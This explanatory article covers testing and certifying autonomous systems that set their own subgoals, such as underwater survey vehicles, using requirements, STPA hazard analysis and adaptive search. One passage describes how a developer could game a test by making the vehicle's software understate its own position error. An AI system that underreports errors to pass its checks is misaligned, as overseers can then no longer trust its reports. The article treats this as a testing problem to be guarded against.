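# Testing and certifying autonomous systems that choose their own subgoals

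## What it means for a system to choose its own subgoals

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task without continuous human control. Some follow a preset route or list of steps. Others receive only an end result to achieve, called an *objective*, and work out the steps as they go. The intermediate goals that such a system sets for itself are *subgoals*. It forms, ranks, drops and replaces them while it runs, a process called *goal reasoning*. Underwater survey vehicles, military drones, self-driving cars and general-purpose AI agents can all do some of this. Whoever deploys one has to judge in advance whether it will choose acceptably, but engineers developed most test methods for machines that make no such choices.

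### Automation, autonomy and AI

The Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015), a plan by US military researchers for work on testing, distinguishes automation from autonomy. An automated system performs only the specific actions its designers gave it, typically as fixed responses to well-defined conditions, such as an autopilot holding altitude. An autonomous system can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) instead describes autonomy as people delegating a task to a machine, with artificial intelligence as one means of carrying it out.

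Defining autonomy by delegation suits testers better because it separates the component from the job. An image classifier is an AI component, and a tester can measure its accuracy without specifying a mission. But whether a vehicle does the job its operator delegated depends on hardware, software and circumstances together. A system can also be autonomous without machine learning, if it plans using hand-written rules.

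Delegation comes in degrees. In *Goal Reasoning*, a volume of workshop papers they edited, Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila (2013) contrast goal reasoning with designs in which people give the machine goals, and perhaps a way to break them down, but no way to decide which to pursue. In the same volume, Mark Wilson and colleagues use the term *motion autonomy* for the narrower freedom to get to a given place without help. Motion autonomy can be enough for long missions. The software in *Online Navigation Planning for Long-term Autonomous Operation of Underwater Gliders* (2026) steers real gliders on such missions by following an ordered list of points and starting again when it reaches the end.

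A system with more freedom can change its goals while its task stays the same. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car, which has the same mission on a motorway and in a city centre but pursues different goals in each. Sifakis also separates *transient* goals, which a system can finish and set aside (park, charge the battery), from *invariant* goals, which it must always respect (avoid collisions). Subgoals are transient, and the invariant goals limit which ones are acceptable.

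### A survey vehicle with six choices

In an invented example, an operator tells an underwater vehicle to map a 4-by-5-kilometre area of seabed and return within 30 hours. The vehicle covers the area in twenty parallel lanes, each 5 kilometres long and spaced 200 metres apart. At 5 kilometres an hour, the lanes take 20 hours, which leaves 10 hours for the journey out and back, turns, and any problems. Satellite positioning does not work under water, so between visits to the surface the vehicle uses dead reckoning, estimating its position from its own speed and heading, and the errors accumulate.

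At each decision point, which might be the end of a lane or an unexpected event, the software picks one of six subgoals.

| Subgoal | A good reason to choose it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Survey the next lane | The map is incomplete, and time and power allow | An hour, and the power to run the lane |
| Surface for a position fix | The position estimate has drifted too far for a usable map | Time, power, and some risk from ships |
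| Save power | The battery is draining faster than planned | Slower progress |
| Inspect an object | The sonar shows something the operator would want to know about | Time away from the survey |
| Wait | A ship is overhead, or a current will soon ease | Time |
| Return | The remaining time or power barely covers the way home | Whatever is still unmapped |

Whether each of these is right or wrong depends on the situation. Turning for home at hour 12 is good judgement if the vehicle's battery is failing, but a fault if the vehicle is healthy.

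### The goal-reasoning cycle

*Goal-driven autonomy* is a much-studied form of goal reasoning. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha introduced it in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (2010), along with a software agent that they tested in a Navy training simulation. They found that every part of the agent's design contributed to its performance. Wilson and colleagues then described the goal-driven autonomy cycle for an underwater vehicle.

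First, a planner takes the current subgoal and produces a sequence of actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and the states $x_1, \dots, x_n$ expected to follow from them. The last expected state satisfies the subgoal. In the survey, for example, the planner might predict that the vehicle will reach the far end of lane nine after 60 minutes with a certain charge left in the battery.

After each action $a_i$, the software compares the observed state $s_i$ with the prediction $x_i$. Any difference is a *discrepancy*. For example, the vehicle might take longer than predicted to reach the end of lane nine, arriving after 70 minutes with correspondingly less charge.

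The software now has to find the cause of the apparent delay. The vehicle may have run against a current, weed may have fouled the propeller, or the speed sensor may be reading low. If the sensor is reading low, the vehicle was never slow and has overrun the end of the lane by about 800 metres.

The new subgoal depends on which explanation the software selects. If a current slowed the vehicle on lane nine, the vehicle should continue, because lane ten runs in the opposite direction and the same current will push it along. Weed would slow it in both directions, which is a reason to save power or return early. If a sensor is faulty, the vehicle should surface for a position fix.

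The software then ranks the new subgoal against those already pending, which might involve lane ten and an odd-looking object the vehicle passed on lane six. In the design by Wilson and colleagues, a goal that ranks lower can stay suspended indefinitely. The planner takes the top-ranked goal and produces a new plan with new expectations, and the vehicle acts on that plan until the next discrepancy.

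If the software explains a discrepancy wrongly, every later step rests on that mistake, however well the vehicle executes its plan. The software can also miss a discrepancy, because it compares its prediction with its own estimate of the vehicle's position, which can be wrong. If a cross-current pushes the vehicle sideways and dead reckoning doesn't account for the drift, the prediction and the estimate still agree, so the software detects no discrepancy and the vehicle goes on mapping the wrong strip of seabed.

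Recent designs use language models for part of this work because they can interpret a loosely worded task. According to *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots* (2026), they also introduce uncertainty when forming goals and subgoals, so the vehicle needs to check their output against safety limits before acting on it. Other researchers build agents that may deliberately depart from the user's instructions. *R-HTN* (2026) distinguishes *compliant* agents, which pursue the assigned task without considering anything else, from *adaptive* agents, which look several actions ahead. If an adaptive agent's plan would take it into a forbidden "red zone", it repairs the plan to avoid the zone while still achieving the user's goal.

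### The loop that testers use

US military testers describe the same activity with an older model, the observe-orient-decide-act loop, which Colonel John Boyd devised to describe human decisions. *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (Tate and Sparrow, 2018) defines autonomous systems as those that run a nontrivial loop of their own, especially in the orient and decide stages.

The Department of Defense guidebook applies the loop to a sample undersea vehicle. The vehicle *observes* by turning sensor signals into data and *orients* by interpreting those data using a stored model of the world and the mission settings. The software *decides* by setting priorities among goals and selecting a course of action, and the vehicle *acts* by carrying it out. The goal-reasoning cycle fits within this loop. Recording 70 minutes on lane nine is observing, noticing and explaining the discrepancy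 is orienting, and forming and ranking subgoals is deciding.

This division is useful because the vehicle observes and acts in the water, but orients and decides entirely inside its computer. A simulator can therefore run the middle stages many times, but someone in a boat cannot see them. A crew that sees the vehicle surface cannot tell whether its software correctly flagged the speed sensor as suspect or mistook a shoal of fish for an obstacle. To find out, they need a *decision log*, a record of how the system assessed its situation, which subgoals it considered and why it chose one. The guidebook also warns that noise or delay in one stage can escalate through the others, and that an integrated system can fail even when every component works.

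### What testers and authorities have to establish

*Verification* checks that a system meets its written requirements. If the specification tells the survey vehicle to turn for home when its battery falls to a set reserve, verification checks that it does. *Validation* checks that the system does what its users need in the conditions of use. For the survey vehicle, that means producing a map its users can rely on in the local currents. The vehicle can pass verification but fail validation if the specified reserve is too small for the local tides. Conditions of use may be *degraded*, meaning that sensors, navigation or communications work poorly for any reason, or *contested*, meaning that an opponent is trying to jam, deceive, capture or destroy the system.

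*Certification* is a formal decision by an authorised body that a system may be used for stated purposes under stated conditions. The approved range of places, conditions and tasks is the *operating envelope*. The Department of Defense strategy of 2015 stresses that test results do not amount to certification. They are evidence, and somebody still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An *assurance case* sets out that evidence as a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use.

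The evidence comes from two kinds of testing. *Developmental testing* takes place during design, to find faults and measure performance. *Operational testing* has typical users operate the system in realistic conditions before it is fielded. It can be short because testers assume that developmental testing has already covered the intended conditions. Tate and Sparrow note that a few scenarios usually suffice for a fighter aircraft: one against one, two against two, and two against four. In 2018 they knew of no comparable way to choose test missions for a system with substantial autonomy.

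### Why a list of required responses is not enough

An ordinary acceptance test uses a list of conditions and required responses. The tester creates each condition and checks whether the system responds as required. When a system's responses are fixed, its designers have written the whole list. They can write part of it for the survey vehicle too, such as the entry for the battery reserve. But "slower than planned" has no single correct response, so the software chooses one at sea, based on an explanation it has just formed.

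Wilson and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that is measuring salinity near the surface when a ship arrives and stops. The right response depends on the setting. If the ship is friendly, the vehicle might surface and ask it to move. A military vehicle in contested waters should perhaps halt and keep silent. In open waters, the vehicle may do best to abandon the measurements and notify its operator. A requirement that specifies one of these responses is wrong in the other two settings, and engineers can write a requirement that covers all three only if they have thought of all three settings beforehand.

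Testing only whether the vehicle maps 20 square kilometres and returns within 30 hours measures what the operator cares about, but that outcome depends on the sea as well as on the vehicle's choices. A vehicle that returns with 14 square kilometres mapped may have chosen well in a bad current, and one that maps all 20 and docks with an almost empty battery may have taken a bad risk and been lucky. In a simulated example that Robert Bobrow and colleagues describe in Aha and colleagues' volume, a driving agent loses traction on ice as it starts a turn. Without goal reasoning, it turns the wheel further and hits a building. With goal reasoning, it suspends its route, gives priority to regaining control, misses the turn and stops safely. A test that checked only whether the car made the turn would fail both versions. The goal-reasoning agent then learns to steer around ice, so its behaviour at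 the next patch differs from what the test recorded.

Operators also want assurance that a system will never do certain things. Tate and Sparrow observe that no demonstration can provide this, although a marksman can demonstrate a hit at 400 metres by making one. Armies rely on screening and training, rather than proof, to keep infantrymen from shooting civilians, but with an autonomous system they have to rely on its design. Engineers know what load a bridge will carry before they build it, but Tate and Sparrow found no comparable theory that predicts an autonomous system's behaviour from its algorithms and training data. Testing every sequence of decisions is also infeasible, because with six options at each decision point, each further decision multiplies the number of possible sequences by six.

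Testers fairly object that no one tests ordinary software exhaustively either. The Department of Defense strategy calls the opposite belief a "misguided assumption" and uses the point to argue for *run-time assurance*, in which a simple, separately checked monitor overrides a complex controller that is about to break a limit. So the gap between old and new systems is partly one of degree. The operator's role has changed more sharply. The same strategy notes that certification has often assumed a human who can make up for software that copes badly with new situations, but the vehicle has no such person thirty hours into a survey with no link to the shore.

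### How the problem came to be recognised

Spacecraft engineers were among the first to need systems that choose their own subgoals, because a distant probe cannot wait for instructions from Earth. In 1999, NASA's Remote Agent software planned activities aboard the Deep Space 1 probe. *Technology Horizons*, a 2010 US Air Force report, stated that developers could already build highly autonomous systems, but that only "relatively low levels of autonomy" could be certified because suitable verification and validation methods were lacking, as quoted in the Department of Defense strategy.

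The subject became a funding priority the next year. Lemnios (2012), then the Pentagon's head of research, told senators that a review involving more than 200 specialists had led Defense Secretary Robert Gates to announce seven priority areas for science and technology in April 2011, including autonomy. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) followed, written by a panel of advisers who had finished gathering information in October 2011. A Department of Defense (2015) briefing repeats the board's definition of autonomy, "self-governing" within specified boundaries, and its call for test techniques specific to autonomy. The board also said that testers lacked experience because the autonomous technology then in the field had bypassed formal testing to meet the urgent needs of the wars of the time.

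A joint working group on testing autonomy, fully active from 2014, concluded in its May 2015 strategy that testing every possible state and input was unachievable. Goal reasoning was still a young field. Aha had written in the preface to the 2013 workshop volume that it had no mature applications yet. Testing was still difficult in 2025, when the Department of Defense guidebook reported that teams can write workable requirements for hardware, power and communications, but that those for autonomous behaviour are "often not tractable".

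## Writing requirements for choices nobody has listed in advance

Testers work from requirements, so a bad requirement undermines every test built on it. In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense describes two mistakes teams make when writing requirements for autonomous behaviour. Some specify the behaviour so closely that the system has nothing left to decide. Others remove everything about the system's decisions as "untestable" and keep only a top-level statement too vague for a designer to tell what the system has to do.

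### The robot arm and the tool

The guidebook's example is a robot arm that has to avoid objects in its workspace while it grasps a tool. The engineers write "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool". Since the tool is an object, no arm can satisfy both. They might then forbid contact only with objects on a list, which removes the contradiction if the tool is not on it. But nobody can list everything that may turn up in the workspace, and if the list omits hands, an arm that hits a technician's hand still meets the requirement. The engineers could instead write "the arm shall operate safely", but then two testers could watch the same movement and disagree about whether it passed.

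The Department of Defense partly attributes this to systems engineers' lack of expertise in autonomy. But expertise would not remove the underlying difficulty, because a complete requirement would have to list the available actions and the circumstances in which each is correct. People who write instructions for human operators rarely have to include all of this, because the operators fill in what is missing. A technician told to fetch a tool without touching anything understands that touching the tool is allowed.

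The department advises teams to state what the system should do rather than how, unless the method also matters. It also advises them to define which decisions the system makes, require only the minimum capability needed, check the requirements for conflicts, and write down the operating constraints they have assumed. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't cover what a requirement about a choice should contain.

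### Limits and an operating envelope

Requirements can rule out unacceptable subgoals instead of listing correct ones. For example, a rule against starting a lane without enough charge to get home leaves the software free to choose any other subgoal, including ones its designers never thought of.

How much engineers can settle in advance depends on the subgoal. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, classify the changes a system makes to its own configuration, and their classification applies fairly well to subgoals. Some changes do not affect safety. If engineers can show before launch that every option in a fixed set is safe in all conditions, the software can choose freely among them. Other options are safe only under stated conditions, which the software must confirm each time. If nobody can list the options beforehand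 or show that they are safe, the system must assess each one while it runs.

Most of the survey vehicle's six subgoals are safe only under certain conditions. Even waiting uses charge that the vehicle may need later. Inspecting an object is more open-ended, because the software has to plan a route around something nobody knew was there. A designer could restrict this by allowing inspection only from at least 20 metres away, but the images would be poorer. The vehicle also needs a way to enforce such limits at sea, which run-time assurance provides.

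If the requirements only set limits, a vehicle can satisfy them by returning as soon as it is launched, because it will then never run out of power or surface under a ship. The requirements therefore also need to set a minimum performance, for example that a vehicle with no faults in still water maps at least 18 of the 20 square kilometres.

Every limit also depends on assumptions about the surroundings. A charge reserve that is ample in a current of 1 kilometre an hour may be too small in a current of 3. The operating envelope records these assumptions, and a narrow envelope makes requirements much easier to write and test. But the Department of Defense warns that simplifying the conditions in this way may leave the requirements inadequate. The real sea may be rougher than the specification assumes. A vehicle can also leave its envelope without detecting it, as when a cross-current pushes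 it sideways. A requirement can only specify what the vehicle should do when it does detect the change, such as surfacing and reporting.

### Treating a bad decision as a control failure

Engineers still have to find out which limits they need. Traditional hazard analysis starts from components that might break, so it tends to miss cases in which every component works but the system makes a dangerous choice. Diemert and Weber make a related criticism of earlier methods for self-adaptive systems, saying that those methods looked for faults in the machinery under control and ignored the software doing the adapting.

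System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a control problem. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates this with the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. When the lander's legs unfolded, they set off false touchdown signals. Engineers knew about these signals, but the software requirements didn't mention them. The software interpreted the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, although no part had failed. Thomas (2024) analyses the shutdown as an unsafe command that the software gave because it had wrongly registered the spacecraft as being on the ground, where the command would have been correct.

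The method has four steps, which an analyst could apply to the survey vehicle as follows.

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. The losses might be injury to people on a ship, loss of the vehicle, and an unusable map. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in the worst surroundings, such as having too little charge to reach the recovery point. Turning the hazard round gives a constraint: the vehicle must always have enough charge to get there. The constraint should not dictate a solution, so designers remain free to fit a bigger battery or plan a shorter survey.
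2. Draw the control structure. The operator gives the vehicle an objective, the goal-reasoning software picks subgoals, a simpler controller steers, and the sensors send information back.
3. Identify unsafe control actions. For this vehicle, choosing a subgoal is a control action, and the analyst asks how each choice could lead to a hazard.
4. Work out why each unsafe action might happen, and how a safe one might fail in execution.

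For the third step STPA supplies four prompts. Applied to the subgoal "return", they might produce this:

| Prompt | Example for "return" |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The vehicle goes on surveying when its charge barely covers the way home |
| Provided, and causes a hazard | It sets off with a fouled propeller when it should surface and call for help |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | It sets off before taking a position fix, and heads the wrong way |
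| Too long or too short | It breaks off the journey home to inspect an object |

In the fourth step, the analyst might explain the first of these without assuming any fault. The software calculates the journey home from the vehicle's speed through the water, which doesn't account for the current running against it. The vehicle runs out of power even though the sensors and software work as designed.

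STPA suits systems that choose their own subgoals because whether a control action is unsafe depends on its context, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes in applying the method to AI. But analysts still have to think of the contexts. STPA's prompts make their search more orderly without guaranteeing that it is complete, and the number of results grows quickly. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which analysed advanced AI systems, found several unsafe control actions for each control action.

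Some evidence suggests that the effort is worthwhile. The Department of Defense describes a 2023 case study in which a team applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews but before the flight test. The team found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Some of the issues involved ambiguous procedures for the handover between the autonomous controller and the human. The reviews had clearly missed a good deal, but the count does not show how many of the issues would have caused an accident, or how many others the STPA team also missed. The department adds that the quality of the results depends heavily on the analysts, and that STPA does not itself produce probabilities. Engineers may conclude from STPA that a charge reserve is needed, but they need another method to set its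 size.

Tracing constraints back to losses can also help when requirements conflict. Leveson and Thomas recommend that stakeholders rank the losses, and each constraint then takes the rank of the loss it traces back to. Suppose a ship stays above the survey vehicle until the vehicle's battery is nearly down to its reserve. If injury to people ranks above loss of the vehicle, and loss of the vehicle above an incomplete map, the vehicle should give up the survey and head home submerged.

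Strictly ranking collision avoidance above mapping would keep the vehicle at the dock, because any reduction in risk would outweigh any amount of mapping. A threshold avoids this by letting mapping take priority once the risk is low enough, for example when the nearest ship is more than 500 metres away.

### Three requirements for the survey vehicle

With an envelope that allows currents of up to 1 kilometre an hour, an engineer might write:

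1. The vehicle shall not start a lane, an inspection or a wait unless it has enough charge to finish it, travel to the recovery point against a current of 1 kilometre an hour, and arrive with 15 per cent left.
2. The vehicle shall not start a lane while its estimated position error is above 50 metres.
3. The vehicle shall not begin to surface while a ship is within 500 metres. If a ship stays that close for 20 minutes, the vehicle shall choose a subgoal that does not involve surfacing or waiting.

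None of these requirements specifies the best subgoal, but a tester can set up the conditions for each and check whether the vehicle makes a forbidden choice. For the first, suppose that a full battery lasts 40 hours, so each hour uses 2.5 per cent, and that the next lane ends 16 kilometres from the recovery point. Against the current, the vehicle covers 4 kilometres an hour instead of 5. The lane then takes 1.25 hours and the journey home 4 hours, using about 13 per cent of the charge in total. With the reserve, the vehicle needs about 28 per cent to start the lane.

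The second requirement has a loophole, because it depends on the vehicle's own estimate of its error. An undetected cross-current could leave the vehicle 150 metres off course with an estimated error of only 30 metres, and it would start the lane and pass the test. Worse, a developer could improve the test results by making the software estimate smaller errors. A vehicle that always estimated its error at 10 metres would never break the rule, and would save time by surfacing less often.

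To close the loophole, the engineer could require the vehicle's true position to be within 50 metres of its estimated position at the start of at least 95 per cent of lanes. This requirement is better, but it can be tested in fewer places because testers must know the true position. That is easy in a simulator and possible on a test range with its own tracking equipment, but on a real mission there is usually nothing to compare the estimate with.

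This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, expect the problem to be severe for autonomous systems, since machine learning is very good at optimising whatever its developers measure. They recommend measuring each aspect of performance in several ways, testing in varied places, and telling developers the mission and its broad standards but not the exact scoring criteria. They also want requirements to include an overall judgement of how well the system performed the mission. Contractors may reasonably object to being scored on criteria they cannot see, and an overall judgement brings back some of the vagueness the requirements were supposed to remove.

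### Judging a choice apart from its result

Suppose the vehicle starts that lane with 27 per cent charge and no measurement of the current. The water happens to be still, so the lane and the journey home use 10.5 per cent, and the vehicle arrives with 16.5 per cent. Starting the lane was a bad choice despite the successful result, because against a current well within the envelope the vehicle would have arrived with less than 14 per cent.

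A tester can judge the quality of a choice separately from luck by rerunning the same decision point in a simulator, each time with a different current consistent with the vehicle's readings. If the vehicle uses some of its reserve in 30 runs out of 100, the choice was poor, regardless of what happened in the actual run. The accuracy of this figure depends on how realistic the simulator's mix of currents is, and the figure does not show why the software made that choice.

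Sparrow, Tate and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that advises the US government, worked on that explanation in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018). They split a decision into perceiving, reasoning and selecting, and look for the stage at which it went wrong. They call a selection a "bad choice" only if it conflicts with the mission's goals and priorities even though the system's understanding of the world was complete and correct. If the survey vehicle misreads its speed, its perception is at fault. If it reads its speed correctly but attributes it to a current when the propeller is fouled, its reasoning is at fault. It makes a bad choice only if it identifies the fouled propeller, has every other relevant fact right and carries on surveying anyway.

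Sparrow and colleagues also distinguish incorrect information about the world from incomplete information. Their example is a car that brakes using feedback from its wheels. The feedback may be accurate, but it may not be enough for braking on ice if the car lacks data on the temperature or recent weather. The car might then need another sensor, because better decision software would not supply the missing data.

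In the same paper, Sparrow and colleagues use the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 to show why the diagnosis matters. Early reports suggested that the car had detected her but taken no evasive action. Before investigators had finished, Sparrow and colleagues listed several possible reasons. The software might have mistaken her for something harmless, such as a plastic bag, or misjudged where she was relative to the road. It might have predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Or it might have recognised the danger but left the response to the safety driver, because its designers wanted to avoid constant braking for false alarms. Each explanation calls for a different repair, and the last would require changing how the car and driver share the work.

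Some shortcomings cannot be fixed. A Doppler radar detects targets by their motion, so it should find fast-moving ones easily, and if it misses them, something is broken. With slow targets, engineers have to trade missed detections against false alarms. A stationary target may be indistinguishable from its background. A radar that is working as well as it can will fail a requirement for equal performance on all three kinds of target.

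The method can be difficult to apply. Sparrow and colleagues acknowledge that some AI systems, like people, do not divide cleanly into perceiving, reasoning and selecting. Even where the stages are separate, a machine's internal representation of the world may look nothing like a human's, so testers may struggle to compare it with the facts. Testers also have to work out which errors matter for a given mission. A 30-metre error in a ship's position is trivial when the vehicle is on the seabed and the ship is far away, but not when the vehicle is about to surface beside it.

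Porter and colleagues, also at IDA, suggest two other ways to assess a system's choice of goals. One is to measure progress during the mission as well as the final result. In American football, the yards gained on each play are better evidence about the choice of play than the final score is. For the survey vehicle, a tester might record the usable area mapped for each per cent of charge. Later decisions and chance events also affect a mission's outcome, so testers would need a great many missions to detect the effect of an early choice from outcomes alone. But suitable measures of progress are scarce, and a poor one can lead to the gaming already described.

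They also suggest having experts review the reasoning behind the choices, as military instructors do with students of tactics. Instructors find that visible performance alone is not a reliable guide, so they ask students to explain questionable decisions. With a machine, this works only if the system can explain its choice or if engineers have a sound model of how it sets goals. The explanation also has to reflect the calculation that produced the choice, because a plausible story composed afterwards would mislead the expert.

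### People as the standard

Where trained people already do the job, their performance can serve as a benchmark. The Department of Defense recommends that autonomous systems meet or exceed the proficiency standards for human operators. A tester could show experienced surveyors the data available to the vehicle at a hundred decision points, ask what they would do, and compare their choices with the software's. This at least defines "good judgement" without relying on one engineer's opinion.

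The department concedes that a relevant human standard may not exist, that some standards need expert interpretation, and that human measures may not fit a machine with new capabilities. In its advice on requirements, it also says that the best way for a machine to do a task may differ from a person's way. A vehicle scored on its agreement with surveyors would therefore lose points for good choices they had not thought of. It makes more sense to compare results over many missions and to treat disagreements as cases to investigate.

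Tests designed for humans also rely on abilities and motives that they don't check. Porter and colleagues give the example of a sixteen-year-old taking a driving test. A quick eye test and a short drive are enough, because the candidate has spent sixteen years seeing, moving about and staying alive, and presumably wants to stay alive. None of this is true of a self-driving car, which could pass the same drive without having any of those abilities in general. Porter and colleagues therefore propose starting from the human test, listing everything it assumes, and testing the machine explicitly on each item. For the survey vehicle, the list would include questions that no examiner would think to ask a human navigator, such as whether the vehicle would put returning home ahead of finishing the map.

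## Choosing which situations to test

Once the requirements are set, testers have to decide which situations to put the system in, because they cannot try them all. Suppose ten features of the environment affect the survey vehicle, such as current, depth, water clarity and ship traffic, and the testers divide each feature into four levels. That makes $4^{10}$ = 1,048,576 combinations. Simulating them all at one a minute would take about two years. Running a 30-hour mission at sea for each would take one vehicle nearly 3,600 years.

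The vehicle's choices add to the problem, because eight decisions among its six subgoals allow $6^8$ = 1,679,616 sequences. Testers can set the current and the traffic, but the software picks the subgoals, so they have to look for conditions that lead it to make the choices they want to see. The Department of Defense estimates in its 2025 guidebook that the conditions and scenarios an autonomous system may meet could easily number in the billions or trillions.

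### Covering pairs and triples

Testers can cover small combinations of factor levels instead of full ones. In *combinatorial coverage*, they choose a set of runs in which every level of each factor appears at least once with every level of every other factor, for example every level of current with every level of ship traffic. Ten factors with four levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of levels, which makes 720 to cover. Each run fixes all ten factors, so it covers 45 of the 720.

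Covering every pair takes at least 16 runs, because current and traffic alone have 16 combinations and each run can contain only one of them. Covering every triple takes at least 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. With ten factors, both minimums are somewhat higher (16 runs can cover every pair for at most five four-level factors), but they are still far below a million.

The saving depends on the assumption that most failures need only two or three conditions at once. If the speed sensor misreads only in cold, fast water, one of the pairwise runs should expose the fault, as long as the chosen levels are cold and fast enough. The runs may miss a failure that needs four particular levels at once. Four factors have 256 combinations, so thirty runs picked without this failure in mind would have only about an 11 per cent chance of including it.

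Coverage of this kind also ignores the order of events. Suppose the survey vehicle needs a position fix. If a ship arrives while the vehicle is on its lane, the vehicle can finish the lane and surface later. If the ship arrives when the vehicle is halfway to the surface, it has to break off its ascent with less charge and a less certain position. Both runs count as "ship present, position uncertain", so a tester who has covered that pair once may never see the second.

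Testers can partly fix this by counting sequences as well. Six subgoals form 36 ordered pairs, including repeats, and a run of eight decisions contains seven pairs, so six runs might cover them all. There are 216 ordered triples, which need at least 36 runs. But testers can't command the vehicle to follow a given sequence, so they have to vary the conditions and check the decision logs to see which sequences occurred. Counting sequences also doesn't distinguish a ship that arrives after two minutes from one that arrives after two hours. The Department of Defense recommends a more direct method, *failure path testing*, in which testers create a chain of faults and check that the system recovers or fails safely, but it concedes that mapping every such chain in a complex system is difficult.

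### Searching for a change in behaviour

Testers who fix their list of runs in advance make no use of what the early runs reveal. *Adaptive search* does, in a loop of four steps:

1. Simulate a varied batch of situations, with the vehicle's decision software making the choices.
2. Score each run, for example on whether the vehicle finished the survey and whether it got home.
3. Fit a statistical model, called a *surrogate*, that predicts the scores of situations nobody has run yet and how uncertain each prediction is.
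4. Pick the next batch where the model predicts a change in behaviour or a likely failure, keep a few runs for unexplored regions, and go back to the first step.

The loop is easy to follow with a single factor, such as battery charge. The survey vehicle needs about 28 per cent charge to start a certain lane. A tester simulates the decision at 10 per cent, where the vehicle turns for home, and at 60 per cent, where it starts the lane. The decision must change between these values, so the tester tries the midpoint, 35 per cent, and the vehicle starts the lane. At 22.5 per cent it turns for home. At 28.8, 25.6 and 24.1 per cent it starts the lane. After seven runs the tester knows that the decision changes between 22.5 and 24.1 per cent, so the vehicle breaks the requirement by starting the lane whenever it has between about 24 and 28 per cent charge. Locating the change as closely with evenly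 spaced runs would have taken more than thirty.

When several factors vary, the point at which behaviour changes becomes a surface, and the search needs the statistical model to follow it. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues developed the Range Adversarial Planning Tool for this at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), and describe it in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (2017). They call the surface a *performance boundary*, where a small change in the situation causes a large change in the result.

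A simulated underwater vehicle had to cross a 2-kilometre area, reach a goal point and travel to a separate recovery point before its battery ran out. The area contained three square obstacles, each 400 metres on a side. The search had six inputs, the east-west and north-south positions of each obstacle. The vehicle's software kept estimating the distance left to travel and turned the vehicle towards the recovery point as soon as that distance exceeded what the remaining charge could cover. Each run received two scores, one for reaching the goal and one for reaching the recovery point.

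To choose the next case, the tool combined the steepness of the predicted change with the uncertainty of the prediction, because steepness alone would have kept it sampling a boundary it had already found and uncertainty alone would have spread the samples evenly. Mullins and colleagues tested the search on mathematical functions whose boundaries they knew, since nobody knows the true boundaries of a real vehicle. It covered nearly the whole boundary in under half as many cases as a standard method of even sampling. Adding a third input greatly increased the number of cases needed. They acknowledge that the search does not avoid this growth, although it does better than even sampling at each number of inputs.

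Scoring the whole mission catches failures that occur even when every component works. *Automated generation of diverse and challenging scenarios for test and evaluation* (2017) notes that these are a particular risk when a system has to choose between mutually exclusive objectives. But the search can only find boundaries in what the testers score, and experts disagree about what counts as good performance. Johns Hopkins APL found such disagreement while developing a toolset for analysing the performance of uncrewed vessels. Some ship's captains wanted a manoeuvre made faster and others wanted it slower, and some preferred a 25-degree turn as the rule of thumb while others preferred 30. A search that scores turns against 25 degrees will therefore report a boundary that the captains who prefer 30 would ignore.

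Noise can make the same situation end differently from one run to the next. In *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019) added random currents and navigation drift to the simulator. They generated 40,000 situations by varying the start time and the positions of an obstacle and a no-go area, and ran each one ten times. The vehicle could detect the obstacle by sonar but had to rely on its own position estimate to avoid the no-go area. Three runs of one situation gave three different results: a complete success, a safe return with the mission unfinished, and a finished mission that broke a safety rule.

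Increasing the drift mixed passes and failures over wider and wider regions, until the tool classed the entire test space as boundary. The remedy was to search for changes in continuous measurements, such as the closest distance to a waypoint, instead of changes between pass and fail. The boundaries then stayed in the same places even when the drift was so bad that the vehicle consistently missed its target. In one pair of neighbouring cases from the pass-or-fail search, the vehicle behaved identically but clipped a no-go area in one of them. In a pair from the continuous search, it made different decisions about when to head for the recovery point.

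A tester of goal reasoning wants to find the second kind of pair, because the difference comes from the vehicle's choices rather than its navigation. Mullins and colleagues caution that outward behaviour alone may still not reveal whether two results came from different decisions.

In 2025, the Department of Defense listed the tool among its resources for boundary testing. Newer work extends the approach to other machines. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) and *SafePlanner* (2026), which concerns the planning model of automated driving systems, cite earlier papers by Mullins on generating scenarios.

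### Searching for the likeliest failure

A boundary search sets only the starting situation, whereas *adaptive stress testing* intervenes throughout the run, so it can find failures that depend on timing. At each time step, a learning algorithm chooses disturbances, such as a gust of wind or another pilot's turn, and the system under test responds. The algorithm receives a reward if the run ends in failure and a further reward for using likely disturbances, so over many runs it learns to cause failures by plausible means.

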